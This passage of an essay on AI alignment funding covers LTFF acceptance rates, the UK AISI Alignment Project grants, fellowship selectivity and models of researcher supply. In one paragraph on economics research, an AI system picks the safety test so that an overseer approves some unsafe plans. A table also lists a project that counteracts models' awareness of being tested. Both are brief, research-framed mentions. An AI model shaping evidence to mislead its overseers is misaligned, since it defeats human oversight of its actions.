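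These two changes are roughly big enough to explain the whole fall without assuming that applicants got worse. Removing 28% of the grants lowers the acceptance rate from 37.4% to 27%. Removing the bottom 40% of the remaining grants lowers it to 16%, a little below the 19.3% that the fund reported. This is only a rough check, because part of the earlier period already had the stricter bar and the fund later paid for some of the grants it had held.

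In August 2023, however, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers told donors that the number and quality of applications were unusually high compared with the previous three years. Applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The fund was trying to raise money, so it had a motive to praise its applicants, but it also told donors not to give if they thought another organisation would use the money better.

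The fund responded to the shortage by cutting the number of grants from about 20 a month to about 13, while the average grant stayed between $37,000 and $38,000. By spring 2024 donations had recovered, partly because Open Philanthropy gave two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to a limit. The bar for funding then fell back to about where it had been in early 2023.

### Two ways to get 20%

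A simple model shows why the rate alone can't settle whether money or people are short. Suppose a fund receives N applications, a share q of them are above its bar, and it has money for K grants of equal size. It will make qN grants if it can afford them and K if it can't. Dividing by N gives

acceptance rate = min(q, K/N)

Here are two funds that can each afford 100 grants:

| | Fund A | Fund B |
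|---|---|---|
| Applications (N) | 200 | 500 |
| Share above the bar (q) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Proposals above the bar | 40 | 300 |
| Grants made | 40 | 100 |
| Acceptance rate | 20% | 20% |
| Grants it could still afford | 60 | 0 |
| Good proposals it turns down | 0 | 200 |

A fund's acceptance rate doesn't show whether it is short of money or short of strong applicants. Suppose two funds each accept 20% of their applicants. Fund A has funded every strong applicant and has money left for another 60 grants. It would fund one more strong applicant, but another million dollars would go unspent. Fund B runs out of money and turns down two good proposals for every one it accepts. It would spend another million dollars on research right away, but one more strong applicant would join the 200 it already can't fund. The 20% rate shows only that the share of applicants who are good enough (q) and the share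 the fund has money for (K/N) are both at least 0.2, and that one of them is exactly 0.2.

The rate can also change when the grants made and the number of strong applications stay the same. Suppose each fund advertises more widely and attracts 100 more applications, all weak. Fund A's rate falls to 13% and Fund B's to 17%, though both make the same grants as before.

Acceptance rates are even less informative for comparing funders. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which had a great deal of money, accepted 69 of more than 1,700 applications to its open call, or 4%. An LTFF manager thought the Future Fund's bar had been, if anything, substantially lower than the LTFF's in 2023, even though the Future Fund accepted a smaller share of applications.

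The LTFF seems to have moved from a position like Fund A's to one like Fund B's. In 2022, one of its managers said it was shorter of great applications than of money. At the time, it was accepting half of the applications that weren't rejected at first glance. It had never spent as much as $7.5 million in six months, because too few applications cleared the old threshold of 2.0. In 2023, with more and better applications, it thought it could spend that much at the same threshold, but it didn't have the money. So its acceptance rate fell as the limit changed from good applicants to money.

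The model assumes a fixed bar, which was unrealistic for the LTFF. The fund generally aimed to spend what it received within months. If it unexpectedly raised a lot of money, it planned to look harder for applications and lower its bar. A fund that does this adjusts the bar until the number of proposals above it roughly matches the number it can afford. Its acceptance rate is then roughly the number of proposals it can afford divided by the number of applications, and the quality of the applicants affects the bar rather than the rate. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, tried to make the best grants it could over decades, so it could keep its bar where it was and leave money unspent.

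### Unspent money and a moving bar

The most obvious way to tell Fund A from Fund B is to compare their bank balances. In July 2023 the LTFF had about one month's spending left, which is strong evidence that it was short of money.

A large balance is harder to interpret, because unspent money is good evidence of a shortage of proposals only if somebody with enough time was trying to spend it. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed, enough for seven or eight months of grants at its 2023–24 pace. The managers closed it because they wanted to spend their time on other projects and because some of the grants they liked best were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund, not because they lacked good proposals. They expected to give about $2.8 million to existing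 applicants and similar projects without significantly lowering their bar, and the remaining $0.9 million or so to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The final round is expected late in 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026).

Knowing how a funder's bar changes with its budget also helps. A funder like Fund B lowers its bar when it gets more money and raises it when it gets less, while a funder like Fund A can lose some of its budget without changing anything. The LTFF's bar rose as its money ran short and fell when donations recovered, so money was affecting which projects it funded.

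In its August 2023 post, the Long-Term Future Fund estimated what it could fund with different budgets. Parikh ranked the real applications from the previous six months by score and worked out how far down the list each budget would reach. Parikh and Zhang then picked applications at random from each resulting section of the list, and Zhang blended them into fictional examples.

| Raised over six months | Threshold | One of the grants this would add |
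|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to move into agent foundations |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $40,000 for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research |

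So lowering the threshold from 2.5 back to 2.0 would have cost another $2.5 million every six months. Even if the fund met its fundraising target, it would turn down about $5 million a year of proposals that it would have accepted before November 2022. That amount is small next to Resolution's $160 million, but it would pay for over 130 grants of the LTFF's average size.

Zhang described one kind of applicant in this gap. A student or recent graduate of a top university asks for a stipend to do independent research. The applicant is clearly committed and better than average, and perhaps has a well-known mentor who likes the project, but the fund's managers don't find it compelling. The median application of this kind was just above the funding bar before November 2022 and a bit below it afterwards.

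The scores are fairly crude. A score of zero is supposed to mean that the grant would do no more good than burning the money, but managers didn't all use the scale in the same way. They also scored carefully mainly when an application was close to the threshold. The scores are good enough to show whether the threshold moved, but they don't show that a grant scoring 3 is worth 50% more than a grant scoring 2.

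### The best proposals a fund turns down

A little more money would buy research of about the same quality if the best proposal a fund rejects is nearly as good as the worst one it accepts, but it would mostly buy worse research if quality drops steeply just below the funding bar. The LTFF's posts on marginal grants, meaning those it would make with a little more money or give up with a little less, help show how steep that drop is. They also give the only glimpse of conceptual proposals that it turned down.

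Only one of the 20 fictional grants in the August 2023 post, for $85,000, is for agent foundations. It would have cleared the funding bar of early 2022 but neither of the two later bars. The applicant had already received a grant to learn about machine learning safety and had produced no substantial results, so the grant's low position may reflect doubts about the applicant more than about agent foundations.

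In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published ten more fictionalised grants, all of which it had narrowly rejected for lack of money. Two involved a good deal of theory. One applicant, who had written several well-received posts, asked for $130,000 for a year of independent research on topics including reflective stability (whether a system that can change itself would keep its goals), value theory, and formal definitions of corrigibility. Another asked for $100,000 to finish a PhD partly about reward learning, in which a system works out what people want from their behaviour or feedback. This applicant planned to show that a system that sees only part of what is going on may learn the wrong goal, because several goals can fit the evidence equally well. Both projects also included research on how neural networks develop during training, so neither was purely conceptual.

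These two make up $230,000 of the $467,000 on the list. Each fictional grant represented one to three real applications from roughly the previous three months. Parikh, replying to a reader, didn't think quality dropped sharply around the bar, though it had in the past. Zhang and colleagues later added that the bar had come down since the post, so donors should now think of the list as grants the fund would narrowly accept. So money does seem to have been the limit for a handful of applicants doing partly conceptual work in late 2023.

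That is the most direct evidence in the LTFF's publications that a shortage of money was holding back conceptual research, but it is weak. The managers chose the examples from the most promising grants they had recently turned down, for a post that asked for donations. The list also covers only proposals near the funding bar. There may have been many other conceptual proposals that nobody considered funding, or many that the fund accepted without hesitation.

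A later list from the Long-Term Future Fund has nine examples at or just below the funding bar, none of them conceptual. The closest to conceptual work is a $65,000 proposal for a benchmark that tests whether language models pursue goals, which is an experiment on existing models. One reader complained that the post didn't show which proposals the fund had accepted and which it had rejected. Nine examples are too few to show whether conceptual proposals had become rarer by then or just weren't close to the bar that year.

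### What rejected applicants do next

A shortage of money matters much less if the people a fund rejects find money elsewhere than if they give up on the research.

In 2021 a commenter under abergal's post argued that if the fund refuses to pay the wage an applicant asks for, it apparently thinks the work is worth less than that wage. The applicant would then do more good by earning the wage in an ordinary job and donating it. By this reasoning, the number of rejections implies that around 80% of applicants should give up on doing the work themselves, and if the fund would regret that, it must have room for more money.

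The chair replied that many of those people could apply with a different proposal that the fund would like better, but thought that finding each of them a better project would take a lot of the managers' time. The first point is a good one. The fund was judging proposals and not only people, so a count of rejections overstates how many applicants had nothing to offer.

Some rejected applicants find other funding. Zhang encouraged people who still believed in their projects to continue in their own time or try other funders, and said they could reapply with a substantially stronger application. Zhang had also written about projects that looked good at first but that the LTFF rejected, often because of private information about them. Other donors later funded many of these, so a grant from another funder doesn't prove that the first rejection was a mistake.

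In the same question session, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied there. Open Philanthropy had no open call for technical AI safety research at the time, so someone the LTFF rejected for lack of money in 2023 might have had few other places to apply.

The LTFF could have estimated how much its grants mattered by following up applicants just above and just below its threshold. Applicants who score 2.4 and 2.6 are probably much alike, so if the fund accepts only the second group, differences in what the two groups do over the next few years are mostly due to the money. If most of the rejected applicants did the same research anyway, the grants made little difference, but if most took ordinary software jobs, the grants were keeping people in the field. The 2023 hold would be a good place to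 start, since it affected many applicants whom the fund had already judged good enough. The fund doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

A follow-up of conceptual researchers would also have to record what kind of research they went on to do, because a theorist who fails to get a grant and joins a team that tests language models is still working in AI safety but no longer doing conceptual research.

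### What the grant lists reveal about conceptual work

The LTFF's public grants database and payout reports list who received money and for what, so readers can find some conceptual grants by hand. Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 to work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which covered half of a two-year stipend, and MIRI paid the other half. The fund had made Kosoy a similar grant in 2020. Alexander Turner received $30,000 in 2020 to study when and why AI designs would seek power, and another $30,000 the following year to define mathematically what it means for a system to avoid side effects. None of these projects relied mainly on experiments with large models.

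The lists of grants leave out rejected applications, so they can't give an acceptance rate. They also leave out some grants, because 52 grantees in the 2022–23 period and 13 in the following period asked not to be reported publicly. The grants described at length in the payout reports aren't a fair sample. The 2024 report describes six in detail, none of them conceptual, and warns that they are probably unlike the average grant.

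Repeat grants can also make a fund's acceptance rate higher than a newcomer's chance of getting a grant. By 2024 the LTFF had supported Logan Smith for two years with $40,000 every six months. If each of those grants began with a new application, Smith accounts for four acceptances. If a fund accepts all 20 of its renewal requests and 14 of 80 applications from new people, its overall rate is 34%, but a newcomer's chance is 17.5%. This matters for conceptual research because many of the people who do it live from one grant to the next, and because someone considering entering the field needs to know the newcomer's chance.

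An overall acceptance rate is compatible with almost any acceptance rate for a small group of applications. Suppose a fund receives 500 applications, 50 of them for conceptual work, and accepts 100. If it accepts 1 conceptual application and 99 others, its acceptance rate for conceptual work is 2%. If it accepts 30 conceptual applications and 70 others, that rate is 60%. The overall rate is 20% in both cases.

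A fund can also be short of money for one subject and short of applicants for another. In September 2023, when the LTFF was at its poorest and was directing nearly all its money to alignment, one of its newer managers said they would be interested in funding efforts to slow AI development to buy time for alignment research. Since the fund did little to seek out such projects, the manager wrote, "we're ultimately bottlenecked by the applications we receive". Conceptual research could have been short of money or of applicants, or of each at different times within a year.

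EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the Transformative AI Fund, with breakdowns by cause area and grant size, starting before the end of 2026. These may provide better figures, but they will help with this question only if they separate conceptual research from other technical AI safety work. For conceptual research, they would need to give the number of applications, how many came from new applicants, how many met the fund's standard, and how many of those the fund could afford.

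## Who applies and who does not

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offered alignment grants to researchers in any discipline, with a theory-heavy agenda. It received more than 800 applications in six weeks. Its staff found about a hundred very promising but didn't have the money to fund them all. This is the best evidence so far that a funder can find new alignment researchers by inviting applications, though probably few of the winning projects are close to agent foundations. Training programmes also turn away nearly everyone who applies, yet some still have empty places. Nobody has counted the people who would rather do conceptual research but never apply.

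### An agenda for outside theorists

The institute's Alignment Project opened with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies, and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. That was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the total at $20 million, and estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

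UK AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. The agenda includes complexity theory, learning theory, information theory, game theory, economics and cognitive science, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges the areas roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. An outside reader, in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wrote in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025) that a core theme was to get more experts in complexity theory and other kinds of theory working on safety, including people who had never done so before. Five months earlier, Open Philanthropy had advised applicants with a choice of topics to avoid its two mainly conceptual areas.

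The economics questions show what the institute wanted from outsiders. Two of them build on a 2011 model by Kamenica and Gentzkow, in which a sender chooses what evidence a receiver will see. Suppose an AI system proposes plans to an overseer, 30% of the plans are safe, and the overseer approves a plan only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without more evidence, the overseer approves nothing. But if the AI system can choose the safety test, it can pick one that passes every safe plan and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. Then 60% of all plans pass and half of those are safe, so the overseer approves every plan that passes, even if it knows how the test works.

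UK AISI asked what happens to a model like this when training can change the sender's goals in response to its behaviour, and the sender knows this and wants to avoid it. Economists mostly treat goals as fixed. An economist who dropped that assumption would be working quite close to the agent foundations question of how a system that changes itself could keep its goals.

### More good proposals than money

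The 800 or more applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is fewer than two per institution on average, so most applications can't have come from the handful of groups already known for alignment research. Staff assessed them all for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, and shortlisted 101. They then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before outside experts and a moderation board reviewed the full proposals. The quality of the final proposals therefore depended partly on the funder's work.

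UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* said applicants should hear the outcome between 5 and 19 November. On 27 November, Irving (2025) was still looking for donors. He wrote that about 100 of the applications were very promising, which left a funding gap of £13–17 million. By February 2026, new partners had brought total funding to £27 million, and UK AISI announced grants to 60 projects.

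The extra money bought more research. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, and the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 of them. With the same applicants, the acceptance rate would then have been about 4% instead of about 7.5%. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's own contribution, about £5.6 million, increased the number of already vetted projects that the round could fund. At the average grant, £5.6 million pays for 12 projects.

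It is less clear why the other 41 on the shortlist were not funded. Irving had wanted £28–32 million in total (the original fund plus the gap he identified), and the project ended up only £1–5 million short of that. Some of the 41 may have failed the expert review, and others may have lost out because the winners' grants were larger than he expected. UK AISI has not said how many it would have funded with more money.

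People who think the field is short of researchers can fairly reply that "very promising" was the funder's own judgment, made while it was raising money. The grants are less than a year old, so nobody knows yet whether the work is any good. Yudkowsky's objection that brilliant outsiders won't know where the hard parts are applies to this round too. But a hundred promising proposals in six weeks are hard to reconcile with the claim that more money for alignment would mostly go unspent. That conclusion is about alignment and control research as a whole, where control means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. How far it extends to conceptual work depends on what the sixty projects are.

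### How much of it was theory?

Descriptions of ten projects give a rough idea of the portfolio. UK AISI describes three to illustrate the portfolio's range. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four in Canada, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* (Stanford MS&E) adds two, and ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) adds one. The classification in the last column is a judgment based on these short descriptions, and some projects could fit a neighbouring category.

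| Researchers | What the project does | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Van Roy (Stanford) | Builds a general mathematical model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system | Theory, close to agent foundations |
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues (Yale, MIT) | Designs rules, incentives and memory for AI systems | Theory |
| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari (Stanford) | Asks what data agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences | Theory |
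| Jin (Toronto) | Seeks provable guarantees for groups of AI agents, using game theory | Theory |
| Kong (Alberta) | Develops statistics to show whether corrective training can be trusted | Theory |
| Silverstein and Ganguli (Stanford) | Tests a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution | Mixed |
| Jiang (Alberta) | Estimates the chance of failures too rare for ordinary tests to find | Mixed |
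| Kahn (Toronto) | Generates physics data for testing theories of how models learn | Mixed |
| LawZero | Builds a system with as little agency as possible | Mostly engineering |
| A group at ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Counteracts models' awareness that someone is testing them | Experiments |

Five of the ten projects are mainly theoretical, and the same share of all 60 would be about 30. The share is also half, three of six, without the Canadian projects, which had a Canadian funder. But the sample is small and wasn't drawn at random. Even in a random sample, five out of ten would be compatible with anything from about a dozen to almost fifty theoretical projects among the 60.

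Only Van Roy's project looks close to agent foundations, since its goal is a general mathematical account of what misalignment is and how it arises. If one in ten of all 60 projects were like this, there would be six, but this estimate is even weaker. Most of the other theoretical projects apply an established body of mathematics to AI. That work is useful, and some of it will need new definitions, but a statistician estimating error rates is doing a different job from someone trying to define an agent. The Alignment Project is therefore good evidence that theorists will apply when a funder asks for theory, but weak evidence about how many people are available to work on agent foundations.

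Several of the grantees were already well known in other fields. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris hold named chairs in economics at Yale and MIT. Colbourn had proposed offering such people perhaps $5 million each for a year, but the Alignment Project attracted a whole team of them with at most £1 million per project. They are keeping their chairs, though, so the grant probably pays for some of their time and more of their students' and assistants' time. A funder who wanted them full-time for ten years would have to offer a lot more.

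### Who could not easily apply

Independent researchers, who do a large share of conceptual work, probably had difficulty with the eligibility and payment rules. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limits eligibility to researchers based at universities, non-profits and companies. Under the same guidance, grants are paid monthly in arrears, based on reports against milestones, with an advance only in exceptional cases. Someone living from one small grant to the next may not be able to wait a month for money as easily as a university can.

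Milestones are also awkward for preparadigmatic research. An experimenter can promise to test four models by March, but someone looking for the right definition of a goal can promise only to work on it, and may discover that the question was wrong. They could still write a plan with milestones, but it would be partly made up, and a scrupulous applicant might prefer not to write one.

The winners also came from fewer countries than the applicants. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the 60 projects are in 8 countries, so applicants from at least 34 countries may have received nothing. Their proposals may have been weaker. Reviewers may also have found it easier to trust applicants from well-known universities such as Stanford, and national funders such as CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research)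 supported researchers in their own country. It's impossible to say how much each factor mattered without knowing how many applications came from each country.

### The second round

The UK government announced the grants in February 2026 and said a second round would open that summer. UK AISI wrote that the scale and breadth of the applications made it optimistic about what the field could do with sustained support. By August, however, a notice on the programme's main page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though UK AISI still expected to run other academic grant programmes.

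UK AISI doesn't seem to have given a reason. It may have had too few people to run another round, since several members of its alignment team had left to found Resolution, which launched in June. That is only a guess from the dates, and the money could equally have run out. A theorist who heard about the first round in autumn 2025 and spent the winter working out a proposal had no round to submit it to the following summer.

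A second round would also have been a better test than the first, because a new, well-publicized fund collects applications from people who have had ideas for years but nobody to send them to. Another hundred promising proposals would have suggested a steady supply, while only twenty would have suggested that the first round had mostly used up a backlog.

### Fellowships that reject almost everyone and still have empty places

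Most newcomers can't apply for a £450,000 grant and instead apply for fellowships, which typically pay them to do research with a mentor for a few months. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many technical research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, based on its author's own data, which were unpublished at the time. It also forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete such programmes in 2026, and found that many programmes accept fewer people than they have room for. These fellowship figures cover AI safety research in general, most of which is experimental.

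These facts seem contradictory partly because one person can send many applications. If fellowships accepted 3% of applications on average, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would imply roughly 67,000 to 83,000 applications, over a hundred times the number of people working full-time in technical AI safety. But if the typical applicant applied to five programmes, those applications would have come from about 13,000 to 17,000 people, with about 15 places for every hundred of them. The true totals are probably lower, since not every programme is that selective.

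There is some evidence that people do apply to several. The author of *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) spent 22 hours on an application to MATS and didn't get in. The author recommends polishing the general part of that application, because most other fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can paste in the same answers. (MATS had accepted 8% of applicants that time, or so the author had heard.)

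The other part of the explanation is that selection is difficult. A programme might have 40 places and 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would do well. Its staff have a few minutes for each application. They pick out 25 applicants who look clearly good enough, and 20 of them do well. The next 15 look doubtful, and perhaps three of them would do well. Each would take up a mentor's time, so the staff leave those 15 places empty. The programme has accepted only 2.5% of applicants and turned away 80 people who would have done well, yet it still has spare places. It would benefit from a better way of choosing applicants, not from money for more places.

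The numbers in this example are invented, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a similar situation, in which some fellowships receive thousands of applications per round, reviewers have very little time for each, and even the best methods of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. The problem is probably worse for theory, because the work is harder to evaluate.

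A program can also have unfilled places in one subject and too many applicants in another. MATS asks people to apply to particular mentors, and the unsuccessful applicant spent 13 of the 22 hours on the mentor-specific parts of the form. A mentor in agent foundations might find nobody suitable in the same round that a mentor in interpretability turns down two hundred people, or the other way round.

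### How many people apply to do theory?

Several programmes train people mainly in theory, or used to, including AFFINE, Iliad, Dovetail and PIBBSS. AFFINE runs a month-long seminar on aligning superintelligence, and Iliad concentrates on mathematical approaches. MATS has also had some theoretical mentors. None of these programmes seems to have published how many people apply to do theory.

The closest thing to a figure comes from Bagiński and Roberts, who write in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* that "an influx of applications" for the seminar in Czechia in April and May 2026 led them to let people take part online as well. Presumably they didn't think the extra applicants were hopeless. But an influx could be 60 people or 600, and an online place costs much less than one in Czechia, so they may have set a lower bar for online applicants.

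*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts PIBBSS and the Iliad fellowship in the same competitive tier as MATS and the fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests there is no shortage of people who want the places. However, its author assigned the tiers with Claude's help and calls them somewhat "vibes based", so they are only estimates.

These programmes could resolve much of this question by publishing three numbers for each round: how many people applied, how many of them the mentors would have been happy to teach, and how many places there were. MATS must already have the number of applicants for each mentor. If theory mentors regularly turn away people they would have liked to take, the field is losing potential researchers it has already identified. If those mentors struggle to fill two places, critics of the funders need to explain where the missing theorists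 are.

### People who never apply

The critics' explanation is that the missing theorists took other jobs. On this view, a mathematics student who worries about AI sees far more fellowships and posts for running experiments than for proving theorems, so the student learns to run experiments and never appears in funders' statistics as a rejected theorist.

Some of the critics say they know people who would rather be doing theory, including a couple who burned out on work they didn't believe in. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from people with a stake in the argument. People who say they would rather do theory also might not choose it if someone offered them the chance.

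Such a student would see that MATS pays its fellows $5,000 a month and gives them another $8,000 a month to spend on computing, though conceptual work needs little of it. OpenAI says that its internal alignment work is largely research that needs its most advanced models and a lot of computing, and that independent researchers can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. That may be a sensible division of labour, but OpenAI pays its own employees far more than most independent researchers earn.

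The best evidence beyond anecdote comes from the Alignment Project. Before July 2025, economists and complexity theorists were absent from the applications to existing funders, which could have looked like a lack of interest. Some very good ones applied once the Alignment Project published questions in the terms of their fields. Most of these applicants were professors working on other things, not alignment theorists who had settled for experiments. Their applications show that who applies depends heavily on what funders ask for, but not that young researchers are abandoning theory for lack of jobs.

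Losing even a few potential researchers would matter because the field is so small. If 5% of 2,000 fellows would rather have done conceptual research, and one in ten of those would be good at it, that is ten people a year. The agent foundations organisations employ about thirteen people in total. A general survey of AI safety researchers could easily miss a group this small.

### What a survey would have to ask

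A useful survey couldn't stop at people who work in AI safety, since many of the missing applicants have presumably gone elsewhere. It would need to include current and former fellows, people whom fellowships rejected, and doctoral students in mathematics, theoretical computer science, economics and philosophy who have never applied for anything. It would have to ask roughly the following:

- Would you choose conceptual or experimental research if the pay and the length of the contract were the same?
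- Have you ever planned a conceptual project and then proposed something else, or not applied at all? What made you change your mind?
- Which funders do you think would seriously consider such a project?
- What is the lowest salary and the shortest contract for which you would switch?
- What have you written or proved that a specialist could read?

The last question matters most, because the number of people who would like to do theory doesn't measure how many would be good at it. Researchers in the field could read a sample of this work without knowing the names or the answers to the other questions.

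People's answers about imaginary jobs are not very reliable. Surveys would get better answers if they gave each person several pairs of realistic offers, with the salary, length, mentor and subject varied at random, and asked which offer in each pair they would take. If people pick the theory post half the time when the pay is equal, but only a tenth of the time when it lasts one year and the experimental post lasts three, short grants are a large part of the problem.

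An experiment with a real call for proposals would be better still. A funder could send two versions to randomly chosen halves of a mailing list, and state in only one that it welcomes work on agent foundations and has set money aside for it. Reviewers who didn't know which version each applicant had seen would then count the conceptual proposals good enough to fund. The list would have to be long. With 1,000 people in each half, a rise from 10 good proposals to 20 could be luck, but with 5,000 in each half, a rise from 50 to 100 almost certainly would not be.

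## How past funding and career prospects shape the supply of researchers

Critics of the funders argue that conceptual researchers are scarce today because of what funders paid for, and seemed likely to keep paying for, five or ten years ago. Nobody has tested this claim on conceptual research, but economists have tested parts of it on other, much larger sciences. Their results mostly support the critics on whether funding keeps researchers in a field. Small grants can stop trained scientists from leaving, and a single rejection can stop them from applying again. The results are more favorable to the funders on whether money can add researchers quickly, because new money tends to raise pay before it raises the number of researchers, and established scientists are expensive to move.

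### Why a shortage can lag years behind a budget

For a student choosing what to specialise in, this year's grants matter less than the years of pay the specialism is likely to bring. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, estimates that a science doctorate means four to eight years of lost earnings after an undergraduate degree. So a student considering agent foundations has to guess what funders will want in about six years, and the best clue is how funders treat the field's current researchers.

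Someone who started a mathematics doctorate in 2020 and finished in 2025 could have seen the FTX Future Fund open and go bankrupt, the LTFF put good applications on hold for lack of money, MIRI part with its agent foundations researchers, and Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual proposals. If people like this switched to machine learning in response, funders in 2025 could accurately report a shortage of conceptual applicants that their own earlier decisions had helped cause.

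Engineering has gone through cycles of boom and bust more than once. When demand jumps, pay rises and more students enrol, but they graduate several years later, when demand may have fallen, and fewer students then enrol. Something similar happened in AI safety when FTX's year of easy funding drew in people who applied to other funders after that money had gone. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen treat government research budgets as an investment in human capital that takes a long time to produce a return. A funder who judges that investment by the next round of applications will miss most of the return.

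However, people can respond only to prospects they know about, and scientists often know little about theirs. Romer's research assistant requested information from 60 leading American graduate programmes in science and engineering. None gave the distribution of graduates' salaries, even after a second request, while seven of ten business schools included salary information in the first packet. A would-be theorist has even less information, since no funder seems to publish how many of its conceptual grantees are still doing conceptual work three years later. Students probably rely on rumour and a few visible cases, so an event like the end of MIRI's team would influence them a lot.

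### Sixteen researchers or eighty

A simple model shows how much entry and exit matter over time. Let S be the number of conceptual researchers, e the number of trained people who join each year, and x the share who leave each year. Then

S next year = (1 − x) × S this year + e

The number stops changing when the people leaving, xS, equal the people joining, e. So in the long run

S = e / x

If four researchers enter the field each year and a quarter of researchers leave each year, the field settles at 16 people. With eight entrants and a tenth leaving, it settles at 80. The average stay is one year divided by the fraction who leave each year, which is four years in the smaller field and ten in the larger.

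| Entrants per year | Share leaving per year | Long-run number | Of whom with five or more years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 25% | 32 | 8 |
| 4 | 10% | 40 | 24 |
| 8 | 10% | 80 | 47 |

Cutting the annual exit rate from 25% to 10% would multiply the size of the field by two and a half and the number of experienced researchers by six, while doubling the number of entrants would only double the field. Experienced researchers could mentor newcomers, so retention probably affects later entry as well. Low retention also discourages students from entering, because hardly anyone would train for six years to join a field where the average stay is four.

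The growth is slow. A field of 16 people that immediately switches to eight entrants a year and a 10% annual exit rate has about 42 people after five years and 58 after ten. If the extra entrants first need three years of training, the field has about 22 people after three years and a little over 50 after ten. The increase over the first three years comes entirely from the lower exit rate, so a funder with a three-year horizon should care more about keeping existing researchers.

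Paying 80 researchers $100,000 each costs $8 million a year, compared with $1.6 million for 16. If a funder trains eight people a year but has salaries for only 16, half of the field must leave every year. An outsider who saw that exit rate might conclude that most of the recruits weren't good enough. Some people should leave, such as a researcher who finds after two years that they have no aptitude for theory, but the model counts their departure as a loss like any other.

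Nobody seems to have published either number for conceptual research. Agent foundations organisations have about thirteen people, so one departure is 8% of the total, and even a perfect count would vary a lot from year to year. Someone could estimate a rough exit rate by finding the conceptual projects in the LTFF's public grants database from 2019 to 2022 and looking up what the grantees do now.

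### Grants that last less than a year

Grant terms give some idea of what a newcomer can expect. Before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy offered career development and transition funding to people at any career stage who wanted to work on global catastrophic risks, especially risks from AI. The money could pay for graduate study, unpaid internships, self-study or a period of exploration. A staff member said in a forum discussion that the grants were one-off by default and that most lasted less than a year, with PhD programmes the main exception. Staff sometimes told recipients funded for independent research explicitly that renewal was unlikely.

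Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, advised people in that discussion not to rely on this money for a career. He argued that changing careers usually takes longer than a year, so nobody should quit a job for a promise of one year's funding. He said applicants should discount informal assurances of a later grant, and either try to negotiate two or three years of funding or find a second funder who would take over if the first one stopped. He thought most of this applied to other funders too, though he suspected that Open Philanthropy's renewals could depend on its reputational and political worries.

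The staff member replied that short grants were reasonable because recipients knew the terms when they accepted, and guessed that most found paid positions in under a year. Habryka agreed that much of the funding could reasonably be short-term. But he still worried that very few organisations had money for the work he considered good, so people who gave up other options might have to take whatever job was available, often at a company building more capable AI.

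Habryka had a grievance because Open Philanthropy no longer funded his organisation, and he described some of his claims about its motives as speculation. His pessimism was also partly wrong, though he had allowed for a decent chance that things would improve within a year or two. He thought that neither Scott Garrabrant nor Abram Demski could get money from Open Philanthropy, but by the summer of 2026 both were at Resolution, on a grant from the same funder under its new name. The career advice is still fairly sound. A theorist whose one-year grant ended in early 2025 would have needed another way to support themselves for more than a year before Resolution existed, and Resolution would then have preferred someone more experienced.

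Another participant wanted first grants to last at least two years and require few outputs. Established alignment researchers would each choose perhaps five people, mentor them occasionally to follow their thinking, and recommend whether to continue their funding. With ten researchers choosing five people each, at $100,000 per person per year, the scheme would cost $10 million over two years and support 50 newcomers, which is a lot for a field of this size. Others doubted that earlier grants to newcomers had produced much.

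Longer grants may not make the research bolder, either. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) surveyed a nationally representative sample of academic researchers, offering each a hypothetical grant whose size and length were varied at random. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Both longer and larger grants reduced researchers' focus on speed, which is more encouraging for theory. Although the grants were hypothetical, the answers suggest that two years of funding would encourage less risk-taking in someone with no job to fall back on than in someone with a permanent post. An independent theorist might spend the second year looking for more funding.

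### Are there posts for theorists?

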